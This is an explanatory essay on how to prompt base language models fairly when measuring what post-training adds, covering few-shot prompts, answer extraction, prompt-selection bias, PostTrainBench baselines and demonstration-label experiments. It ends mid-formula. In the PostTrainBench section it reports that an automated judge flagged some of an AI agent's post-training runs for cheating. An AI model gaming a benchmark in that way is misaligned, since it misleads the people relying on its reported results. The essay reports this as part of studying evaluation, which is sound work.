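# Prompting a base language model fairly when comparing it with post-trained models

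## Base models, post-trained models and how each is prompted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. A *base model* has completed pretraining, the first stage of training, but has not yet had any training to follow instructions or any reward-based training to reason. A *post-trained model* is a base model that has had such further training. To measure what the further training added, researchers give both models the same test and subtract the base model's score from the post-trained model's. The base model's score, called the *baseline*, can change several-fold depending on the *prompt*, the text that the tester gives the model to continue.

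### The three kinds of training

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a Russian model with openly released weights, was trained on 17.5 trillion in the general stage of pretraining alone. This objective does not favour answering a question over continuing a list of questions, because both occur in ordinary text.

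Instruction tuning keeps the training objective but changes the data. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, the developer shows the model requests followed by good answers and computes the training loss only on the answers. OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT in 2022; the openly documented Tülu 3 used about a million. Many developers add a second step, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model trained with either step is called an instruction-tuned model.

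Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no human judge. The developer takes problems with a verifiable result, such as the sum of the primes below 20, samples several attempts at each, and has a program compare the final answer with 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely. Training may pass over the same problems hundreds of times, and the resulting reasoning-tuned models write long working before they answer. Lambert points out that this method can't learn from a problem the starting model always fails, which is why many developers keep only problems that the model already solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Training therefore builds on successes that the earlier model already has occasionally, and a baseline that misses them will make training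 seem to have created more new ability than it did.

### A bare question

A base model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" may answer, but it may also, as in Lambert's example, ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a question about one capital often appears in a list of them. It keeps generating until it happens to produce an end-of-text token or reaches its length limit. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online-gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and then stopped, but a grader looking only for the name would pass both models.

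Automatic graders often require more than the name. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (2026), Erkan, Boll and colleagues argue that format requirements penalise base models especially, because models usually learn during post-training to structure an answer as instructed. On a page of the same title for the company Aleph Alpha, Erkan works through a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The task is to find how many seashells Leigh has if Mimi picks up 2 dozen, Kyle finds twice as many as Mimi, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's.

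The base model correctly writes that 2 × 12 is 24, that 24 × 2 is 48, and that 48 / 3 is 16. But the test requires the final answer in the form "#### 16", which the model never writes. Instead, it copies out the question, writes "Answer: 8", gives an explanation that also arrives at 16, and starts the question again.

The score for this output depends on the rule for finding the answer. Searching for the four hash signs finds nothing, so the output scores zero. Taking the number after "Answer:" gives 8, which also scores zero. But if the tester cuts the text where the model begins to repeat the question, the last number left is 16, and the output gets full marks. A second model acting as judge would also pass it if told to accept the correct answer anywhere in the text. This is arguably too lenient, because a model that writes both 16 and 8 has had two tries at one question. Erkan's own remedy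 is a soft prompt, a few trained vectors placed before the input of the frozen model.

### One question, four prompts

A tester can also prevent much of this trouble with ordinary text. Here is the seashell problem, shortened, in the four forms that evaluations mostly use.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Question: Mimi has 2 dozen shells, Kyle has twice as many as Mimi, and Leigh has a third as many as Kyle. How many has Leigh? Answer: |
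| Few-shot | Question: A box holds 6 pens. How many pens do 4 boxes hold? Answer: #### 24. Question: Ann has 9 eggs and uses 3. How many are left? Answer: #### 6. Question: (the shell problem) Answer: |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | Question: A box holds 6 pens. How many pens do 4 boxes hold? Answer: Each box holds 6, so 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24. #### 24. Question: Ann has 9 eggs and uses 3. How many are left? Answer: She starts with 9 and uses 3, so 9 − 3 = 6. #### 6. Question: (the shell problem) Answer: |
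| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the shell problem, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn with nothing after it |

Each solved example is a *demonstration*, and an n-shot prompt has n of them. Demonstrations give a base model a pattern to continue, including the hash signs and the point at which an answer ends. If the model then generates another question, the tester can cut the output there. A *chain of thought* is the working written out before the final answer. Without it, the few-shot prompt in the table leads the model to produce 16 immediately instead of writing the 24 and the 48 first. Testers later found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had much the same effect, as Lambert recounts in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook.

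Post-trained models are trained on the chat template throughout instruction tuning, but its markers are just odd strings to a base model that has never seen them. One of the textbook's exercises shows this by instruction-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, and printing its output every 50 steps. At step zero the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers of its own. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops. The model probably learned few facts in so little training, but its score on a test that used only the chat template would still improve greatly.

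### Two ways to mark an answer

The tester can avoid generated text altogether. In *log-likelihood scoring*, the test supplies a list of options, and the tester computes how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt. The most probable option counts as the model's answer, so the model cannot ramble or miss the format. Long options have lower probability simply because they contain more tokens, and Brown and colleagues therefore mostly compared the likelihood per token. On three datasets they instead used the ratio

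P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"),

which takes away the advantage of an option that is a common phrase whatever the question.

The other way is to mark text the model generates. This is closer to how people use models, works for questions without a list of options, and allows a chain of thought. It also needs *answer extraction*, the rule that finds the final answer in the text, and the seashell output shows how much the result can depend on that rule. Lambert notes that log-likelihood scoring is more common for models in pretraining, while marking generated text is standard after post-training. Subtracting one published score from the other therefore compares two kinds of test as well as two models.

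When a tester samples several attempts at each problem, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

### Why five examples, or eight

Few-shot evaluation in its present form comes from the GPT-3 paper. In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt, with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one, or as many as would fit. They noted that the zero-shot setting was sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include.

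On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no demonstrations, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, the corresponding scores were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model, and that the demonstrations supplied it. LAMBADA, another of their tests, asks for the last word of a passage. The passage alone does not indicate to a base model that exactly one word is wanted, and many longer continuations are also good English. Fill-in-the-blank demonstrations raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, although a single demonstration lowered it to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or recognises one it met in pretraining. This matters for a baseline because, if the model is learning the task, the prompt is itself a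 kind of teaching.

At first, the context window limited the number of demonstrations. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which held 10 to 100 examples; *Structured Prompting* (2022) puts the typical range at 5 to 100, depending on the dataset. Worked solutions take up more room than bare answers. If a problem and its solution take 150 tokens, eight of them fill 1,200 and leave space for the new problem and its working. This limit explains why the counts stayed small, but not why they settled on particular numbers. In Lambert's lecture, the canonical tests of base models are 5-shot MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 8-shot GSM8K. Convention probably explains these specific counts, because a new score is comparable with an old one only at the same count.

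Evaluators still usually give base models only a few demonstrations, though context windows now have room for many more. Yandex trained its 2026 model on contexts of up to 262,144 tokens but used five demonstrations for most of its tests of knowledge and core skills. Evaluators now usually test post-trained models differently, with zero-shot prompts, and Lambert dates that general switch to early 2025.

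### What "base" means in 2026

Many recent base models do not fit the assumption made so far, that a base model was trained mostly on ordinary text. Yandex trained its model in four stages: the 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, two shorter stages that lengthened the context, and a final stage of 280 billion tokens, about 1.5% of the total, devoted to reasoning and to agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools). The final stage contains long worked solutions to competition problems in mathematics and programming, many of them written by other models, along with public datasets made for post-training and records of tool use from Yandex's own reinforcement learning runs. Yandex stored the tool-use records in a chat template and recommends the same template for later training. The released model is "base" in the sense that it has not yet been trained with reinforcement learning,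 but its training data includes the output of models that have.

Yandex's report names NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as other models with reasoning data in pretraining. In its zero-shot tests, which include no demonstrations, the base versions of both could solve hard problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger model, scored close to zero. With one worked demonstration, the DeepSeek model solved 38.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The sampling settings also differed, so the demonstration may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a tester who gave the model only the question would have concluded that it could hardly program.

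Even plain question-and-answer pairs in pretraining leave habits behind. After Yandex added a batch of them, it asked its model in Russian how long crows sit on their eggs, in wording that could be read several ways. With no demonstrations the model gave the number of eggs. With one, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the right answer, 18 to 19 days. The model had the fact all along. (When Yandex reworded the training pairs in more varied ways, the effect disappeared on the examples it tried.)

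Yandex also tested the model before and after the final stage, using two different prompts on LiveCodeBench. The scores are pass@5, in percent.

| Prompt | Before the stage | After the stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 37.1 | 80.9 | 43.8 |
| One demonstration with reasoning | 63.1 | 69.0 | 5.9 |

The demonstration raised the earlier checkpoint's score by 26 points and lowered the later one's by 12. The drop may have occurred because a demonstration can limit how long a model reasons, as Yandex observes of hard problems in general. If each checkpoint gets the prompt it scores higher with, the gain is 17.8 points. The same four scores therefore give three quite different estimates of the gain from one stage of training.

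The stage did improve the model. Yandex gave both checkpoints the same supervised fine-tuning, which should even out their command of the format, and the later checkpoint still scored higher. At pass@1, it led by 3.8 points on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and by 6.6 points on Codeforces programming problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real software, it led by 54.2% to 31.0%. Before the fine-tuning, the zero-shot gap on HMMT was 72.6 points at pass@32. The two HMMT gaps use different measures, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other, but a reader who saw only the larger gap would get a very different idea of how much the stage added.

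*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Lambert has long described post-training as elicitation, comparing the base model to the chassis of a racing car that a good team tunes all season. When the Allen Institute for AI changed little besides the post-training of its small model OLMoE, the average score rose from 35 to 48. The gain shows how much post-training matters, but both scores belong to post-trained models, so they don't show whether the extra 13 points came from abilities the base model already had or from new ones. Lambert now thinks the elicitation view fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. To measure how much new ability post-training gave a particular model, researchers need a baseline from a well-prompted base model, because poor prompting also widens the score gap.

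## What a fair comparison holds equal

A researcher who wants a well-prompted base model still has to decide what to hold equal between the two models. Identical text may suit only one of them, but if each model gets the text that suits it best, they are no longer taking quite the same test. At least six standards are defensible, each suited to a different question.

| Standard | What the two models share | Question it answers |
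|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | The exact input | How did training change the response to this input? |
| Best prompt | A search for the best input, on data outside the test | How much can each model do when prompted well? |
| Equal prompting effort | The number of prompts tried, or the hours spent | Which model serves a tester with limited time better? |
| Equal task information | The instructions and demonstrations, in any layout | Which model does more with the same description of the task? |
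| Equal inference cost | Tokens or computing time per question | Which model does more for the same running cost? |
| Ordinary use | Only the questions | What score would a typical user of each model see? |

Using the same prompt for both models can still favour one of them, even though only the weights differ, as in a controlled experiment. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, deliberately used one sentence-completion format for base and instruction-tuned models. Its appendix acknowledges that this could bias the results against the instruction-tuned models and describes a second test that gave 21 of them questions in their own chat templates.

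Sometimes it hardly matters whether both models get the same prompt format or each gets the one it does better with. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places, sampled each answer 8 to 12 times and graded the most common one. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B got 88% right when it completed sentences such as "The area of X is". The instruction-tuned version got 58% with completion prompts and 59% through its chat template. The base model leads by 30 points in the first comparison and 29 in the second, so the prompt format can't explain much of the difference. Format matters slightly more for Mistral-Nemo. Its base version scored 71%, and its tuned version scored 63% by chat but 66% by completion, so a tester who assumed that a chat model does best in chat would overstate the base model's lead as 8 points instead of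 5.

Equal effort is hard to define. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) by design does not tailor its prompts to any model. It gives every model the same short general instruction, followed by a direct question for the instruction-tuned models and a statement to complete for the base models. The effort is equal but low, which probably favours post-trained models, because instruction tuning largely trains models to handle requests that nobody has carefully prepared.

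Equal information and equal inference compute can also conflict. Worked solutions lengthen every prompt, while a reasoning-tuned model may need none but write a long chain of thought. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) uses a version of the equal-compute standard, comparing the two kinds of model under "comparable inference-time scaling". A comparison based on ordinary use gives the base model a customary prompt, such as the 8-shot GSM8K prompt that Lambert lists, and the post-trained model a zero-shot chat prompt. The result is useful to someone choosing between two models, but it can't isolate the effect of training because the prompt changes along with the weights.

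### The gap in symbols

Let B be the base model, T the post-trained model, and s(M, p) the score of model M under prompt p, with the questions, the marking rule and the sampling settings fixed. The same-prompt gap is

G_same(p) = s(T, p) − s(B, p),

and it can differ for every p. The best-prompt gap is

G_best = s(T, p_T) − s(B, p_B),

where p_T and p_B are the prompts that work best for each model on questions outside the test.

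Many published comparisons report neither. The tester gives B some default prompt p₀, gives T another prompt q, and subtracts. Adding and subtracting s(B, p_B) splits that measured gap in two:

s(T, q) − s(B, p₀) = [s(B, p_B) − s(B, p₀)] + [s(T, q) − s(B, p_B)].

The first bracket is the part of the gap that closes when the base model is prompted better, and the second is the rest, which readers tend to credit to training.

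This split depends on how well each model's prompt was tuned. In practice, p_B is only the best prompt anyone has tried for the base model, so a longer search may move points from the second bracket to the first. If nobody tuned q, the post-trained model's prompt, the bias runs in the other direction. Suppose better prompting raises the base model from 20% to 45%, and the post-trained model scores 60% with its default prompt. The remainder is 15 points. If a tuned prompt would have raised the post-trained model to 70%, the gap between the two models at their best prompts is 25 points, and the remainder understates it by 10 points.

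The credit given to prompting and to training also depends on which change is made first. On LiveCodeBench, Yandex's later checkpoint with one demonstration scored 31.9 points higher than the earlier one with a zero-shot prompt. If we change the prompt first, prompting accounts for 26.0 points and training for 5.9. If we apply the training first, training accounts for 43.8 points and prompting for −11.9. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. Both also use only average scores, so a prompt that closes half of a gap may do so on quite different questions from the ones that training helped with.

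### A baseline of 7.5 or 18.1

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. *PostTrainBench* tests whether AI agents can do post-training themselves. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, and had to submit a trained model.

Rank and colleagues scored every submission with the same prompts, which used a chat template and no demonstrations, except for ten on GSM8K. They fixed the prompts to measure how far agents improve a model "through training alone", since an agent could otherwise get credit for finding a better prompt. They tested the original base models both this way and with few-shot prompts and no chat template. Here are both baselines beside the best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and the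 developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models.

| Test | Base, fixed protocol | Base, few-shot, no template | Best agent | Official instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
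| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent gained 15.7 points over the 7.5 baseline. Few-shot prompting gained 10.6 points, about two thirds as much, without any training. The official models gained 43.6 points, and prompting alone achieved about a quarter of that. Reporting that the agent tripled the base score would therefore mislead readers about what its training added, but professional post-training still greatly improves these models over the few-shot baseline.

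Most of the agent's remaining lead comes from BFCL, where the model must write a function call with exact syntax and argument values. The agent gained 74 points there, while the few-shot prompt gained almost nothing. Without BFCL, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the few-shot base models average 19.4 and the agent's models 18.9. However, the agent's average includes HumanEval, where 8 of its 12 runs received the untrained model's score because an automated judge flagged them for cheating. The judge flagged 12 of the agent's 84 runs overall. Without HumanEval as well, the averages are 17.8 for few-shot prompting and 18.1 for the agent. On the other five benchmarks, up to ten hours of autonomous training improved the average about as much as a different prompt did.

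Even 18.1 probably understates what the base models could do. Three of the four scored zero on BFCL with the few-shot prompt. One of them, Qwen3-4B, completed 67.7% of the HumanEval functions, so it could clearly write valid code, and its zero on BFCL may reflect another failure of format. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored only 0.5% on HumanEval with few-shot prompting, but it passed 37.3% of 150 problems after an earlier agent, Claude Opus 4.5, fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of coding examples in one run. Gemma is very unlikely to have learned to program from nothing in such a short time, so a prompt better suited to it would likely have shown some of that ability before the fine-tuning.

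Rank and colleagues call the 7.5 row "zero-shot", but its GSM8K score already comes from a 10-shot prompt, so adding demonstrations to a bare question can't explain the jump from 20.4 to 45.0 on that test. Removing the chat template, whose markers mean little to most base models, is a more likely cause. On GPQA, the two baselines are 8.5% and 22.6%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. The 14-point gain from better prompting is therefore not evidence that the models, on average, knew any graduate-level science.

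The 7.5 baseline is still reasonable for ranking agents, since they all start from the same models and face the same protocol. But it affects the ranking indirectly, because Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by the inverse of the difference between the official and base scores. Using the few-shot baseline in that formula would raise GPQA's weight from 22% to 32% and lower BFCL's from 7% to 5%. The best agent's lead over few-shot prompting would shrink from 5.1 points to 3.6.

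The choice of baseline has also passed into later work. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected records of agents post-training models in order to teach other agents to do it. They kept a record only if the trained model closed more than half of the distance to the official one:

g = (s_post − s_base) / (s_instruct − s_base) > 0.5.

With Rank and colleagues' averages for GPQA, this formula gives base models with few-shot prompts a score of (22.6 − 8.5) / (36.2 − 8.5) = 0.51. They would pass the threshold without any post-training, even though their average of 22.6 is below the score expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues require the same protocol for all three scores, so nobody could submit a prompt in place of a trained model. But an agent could reach the threshold by teaching a model little more than how to format its answers.

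Agents have improved since the first version of the benchmark. The abstract of the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives the best agent's score as 27.9, while the official models' score is unchanged at 51.1. If the baselines still hold, few-shot prompting matches about half of that agent's gain instead of two thirds. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 scored 36.56 before they fine-tuned it on their records and 48.24 after. Those averages cover six tasks instead of seven, so they can't be compared with the older baselines. Rank and colleagues expected agents to raise the score from 7.5 to around 30 fairly easily, because teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers would be enough. By their account, the first 20 or so points of improvement need not involve much new ability.

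### Solved examples on one side

One objection to the few-shot baseline is that it gives the base model solved examples of the task, while the post-trained model, tested zero-shot, gets none. If ten GSM8K solutions teach the base model how to break up a word problem, its score partly reflects that teaching, and the gap between the two models understates what post-training added.

Putting ten examples in the base model's prompt can bias the comparison. The usual defense is that ten are negligible next to the thousands used in post-training, but those thousands are the treatment whose effect the comparison is supposed to measure. A drug trial would not give its control group a small dose just because the other group had received a large one.

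Whether demonstrations give the base model an unfair advantage depends on what they convey. Some of what they convey is the test's conventions, such as the four hash signs, the expected length and where to stop. A post-trained model usually learns these from an instruction or already follows similar ones, so supplying them to the base model removes a handicap unrelated to arithmetic. A worked method, however, may supply part of the ability being tested. One way to separate the two effects is to use demonstrations from an unrelated task with the same answer format. If the score rises about as much as it did with the original demonstrations, the model needed the format more than the method.

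Giving both models the same demonstrations can hurt the post-trained one, much as a demonstration lowered the score of Yandex's later checkpoint. The best-prompt gap therefore seems the strongest choice for measuring what training added, provided that the search covers zero-shot and few-shot prompts for both models. The search can then give the post-trained model any demonstration available to the base model, and leave demonstrations out if they lower its score. The base model may still learn from the demonstrations, so they can still distort the comparison, but no one can object that only one model was offered help.

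### The best of ten prompts

Searching for the best prompt introduces its own error. If a model's true accuracy is 50% under every prompt, its score on a 30-question test, the length of one year's AIME, has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. If a tester tries ten prompts and reports the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high by chance. The tester will report about 64%, and the extra 14 points will look like successful elicitation.

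That figure assumes the ten errors are independent. They are usually correlated, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and an easy set raises every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls to about 10 points. A larger test reduces the excess more, to 2.4 points with 1,000 questions and independent errors.

Choosing the best of ten prompts for each model can inflate their scores by different amounts. On 30 questions, a post-trained model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 points, and its best prompt would score about 8 points too high. This estimate uses a normal approximation, which is rough so close to the maximum score. A base model with a true accuracy of 50% would gain about 14 points from the same procedure, so prompt selection alone would shrink the gap between the models by almost 6 points. Trying the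 same number of prompts on each model is fair only if the tester also chooses the prompts on one set of questions and reports the scores on another.

Khalil and Mourad acknowledge this problem in their test of areas. They chose each model's best wording on the same 100 rows they scored, and they warn that the numbers are a little too high and that the table is best used for ranking. Their later results mostly avoid the problem, because they fitted the prompt formats and thresholds on training data and the competition's organisers scored the final systems on a separate test. On that test, the base model led on areas by 20 points instead of 29. The systems also differed in other ways, so selection may not explain the smaller lead, but the lead is clearly real.

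On a stricter view, even a separate validation set can be too much help. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers who reported learning from a handful of examples had often used many more to select the prompt. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning, as distinct from true few-shot learning, where the same few examples must be used both for the prompt and for every decision about it. They argued that if a researcher has hundreds of labelled validation examples, the fair comparison is with a model trained on all of them.

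Perez and colleagues then tested how well a prompt can be chosen under the strict rule. They ran nine models of up to 175 billion parameters on LAMA, a collection of factual questions such as where Dante was born, using up to 16 wordings for each of 41 relations. With five examples, they scored each wording by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means predicting each example from the other four. Wordings chosen this way, or by a related criterion based on data compression, did 5 to 7 points worse on average than the best ones. For most model sizes, the wording chosen by cross-validation beat a random one only about 56% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases it lost about 13 points. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not clearly help.

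Some of the 5 to 7 points may be selection bias, since Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its accuracy on the test. But their warning about false progress also held for ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. ADAPET had appeared to beat two earlier methods, with an average of 77.3 on a set of language tasks. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples alone, it averaged 73.0, below the published scores of both earlier methods. Even "zero-shot" results can depend on labelled data. The developers of CLIP, an image classifier, tuned its prompts and label names on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, which they reported improved accuracy by 5%.

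How far this argument applies to a baseline depends on what the baseline is for. Someone who wants to know how a base model would perform on a new task with five labelled examples should follow the strict rule. Someone who wants to know what the model could do before post-training can reasonably use a validation set to choose a prompt. Choosing one of ten fixed prompts conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic. The wording and demonstrations in the prompts may contain much more information, so the tester should publish all ten.

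Perez and colleagues recommend the same. They also recommend reporting the selection criterion and the number of labelled examples that influenced any decision, and ideally running the test only once. They advise against borrowing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. Using a customary prompt can introduce the same bias. If the people who first wrote an 8-shot GSM8K prompt kept it because it scored well on the GSM8K test, everyone who has used it since has been using a prompt selected on that test.

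## Experiments on the examples placed in the prompt

A tester who chooses demonstrations without using the test questions may still not know how those demonstrations affect the model. Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations point a model to a task it already knows or teach it a new one. Researchers have since tried to separate the two effects by changing one property of the demonstrations at a time. For a test in which the model judges whether a claim is true, the table below lists the possible effects of demonstrations, from the least help to the most.

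| Demonstrations | Example placed before "Claim: 7 × 8 = 54. True or False?" |
|---|---|
| None | (nothing) |
| Same format, another task | Claim: Lisbon is in Spain. False |
| Right task, random labels | Claim: 6 × 9 = 54. False |
| Right task, gold labels | Claim: 6 × 9 = 54. True |
| Gold labels with reasoning | Claim: 6 × 9 = 54. Six tens are 60, and 60 − 6 = 54. True |
| Most similar to the test question | Claim: 7 × 8 = 56. True |
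| From the test itself | Another of the test's own claims, with its gold label |

Scores don't always rise from one row to the next.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two effects task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the texts and labels in the demonstrations lead the model to a task it met in pretraining, and it then relies on what it already knows. It makes no difference which text goes with which label. For demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K),

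p(y | x_test, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x_test, {x_i}, {y_i}),

so shuffling the labels leaves the prediction unchanged. In task learning, the model picks up the mapping from text to label out of the prompt itself, even if it has never met that mapping before.

Testing with wrong labels can help distinguish these accounts. If demonstrations only trigger recognition, random or reversed labels should work about as well as correct ones. If the model learns from the pairs, random labels should push it towards guessing, and reversed labels should push its accuracy on a two-way task below 50%, because it will have learned to give the opposite answer. A tester can also replace the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Recognition alone doesn't help then, because nothing in pretraining connects "foo" with a bad film review, but a model that learns the mapping can still do well.

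The first results favoured recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. With random labels, most models scored at most 5 points lower than with gold labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a smaller experiment where every label was wrong, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

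Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstration texts with random sentences from an unrelated corpus and kept the labels and layout, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. These tests come closest to the second row of the table, which pairs the right format with another task's content. They suggest that format supplies only part of the benefit. For GPT-J on multiple choice, the unrelated sentences were worse than no demonstrations.

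Demonstrations from a related task can also make a model give the wrong kind of answer. Yandex asked a version of its model how old various writers were, or had been when they died. After a demonstration that gave Pushkin's year of birth, the model answered with birth years for the dead writers, such as 1814 for Lermontov. After one that gave Pushkin's lifespan, it answered with lifespans. With demonstrations that contained no dates, it gave the ages. As with the question about crows, Yandex traced this behaviour to question-and-answer pairs in the training data, so other base models may be less affected. But a tester who borrows demonstrations from another task to show the format should check that they don't influence the answers in other ways.

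### The replies to Min

Two lines of criticism followed. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and examined each one separately instead of averaging. In its main set-up, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for every percentage point of demonstrations with a wrong label. At that rate, a prompt with half its labels wrong loses about 15 points. The rate varied across datasets from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value was for a hate-speech dataset, on which GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-gold and all-wrong labels. The datasets with little sensitivity were mostly ones on which the model hardly beat guessing even with gold labels, so wrong labels could not reduce its accuracy much. Min and colleagues also note that several of their models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets.

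The same paper proposes a useful ratio,

(gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot),

where each term is a score. At 0, correct labels add nothing to what random ones already give. At 1, randomly labelled demonstrations are no better than none.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the right label, for every number of demonstrations that would fit. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered that probability, including on all nine tasks for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Kossen and colleagues think Min's experiments missed most of this because they stopped at 16 demonstrations, measured no probabilities and included only one model above 20 billion parameters. The harm from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations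 and with model size.

The researchers also tested models on private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The model had to identify who wrote each message. LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than chance. A general notion of authorship may have helped, but the models could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model something new, so a few-shot baseline doesn't necessarily measure only what the model learned in pretraining.

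Pan and colleagues' experiments fit both sets of results. Across 16 datasets and three families of base models, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models grew and the demonstrations multiplied, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples. When numbers replaced the labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, while GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 examples to match their gold-label accuracy. Recognition is therefore already present in small models and then levels off, while learning develops as models grow. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with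 worse few-shot performance. The same demonstrations may therefore help two checkpoints of one model by different amounts.

Few of these experiments included a post-trained model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. When every label was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it largely followed the reversed labels. No Flan-PaLM model scored clearly below random guessing. But with "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned models did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning apparently improved the learning of new mappings but increased reliance on the words' familiar meanings even more. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) rotated the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" and concludes that small models also cannot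 flip their labels.

Kossen and colleagues' data on two Falcon models, each tested in base and instruction-tuned versions, show a similar pattern. On the five tasks that don't involve comparing two sentences, random labels hurt the tuned version less in nine of ten comparisons. This is a reason to check the labels in a shared prompt. If some are wrong, a large base model may follow them where its tuned counterpart does not, which would widen the score gap for a reason unrelated to ability.

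### Random, bootstrapped and gold labels on Llama 3.1

The most useful evidence for a tester who wants a strong baseline comes from an attempt to do without correct labels entirely. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a base model labels a dataset by itself. ICM searches for the set of labels D that maximises

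U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

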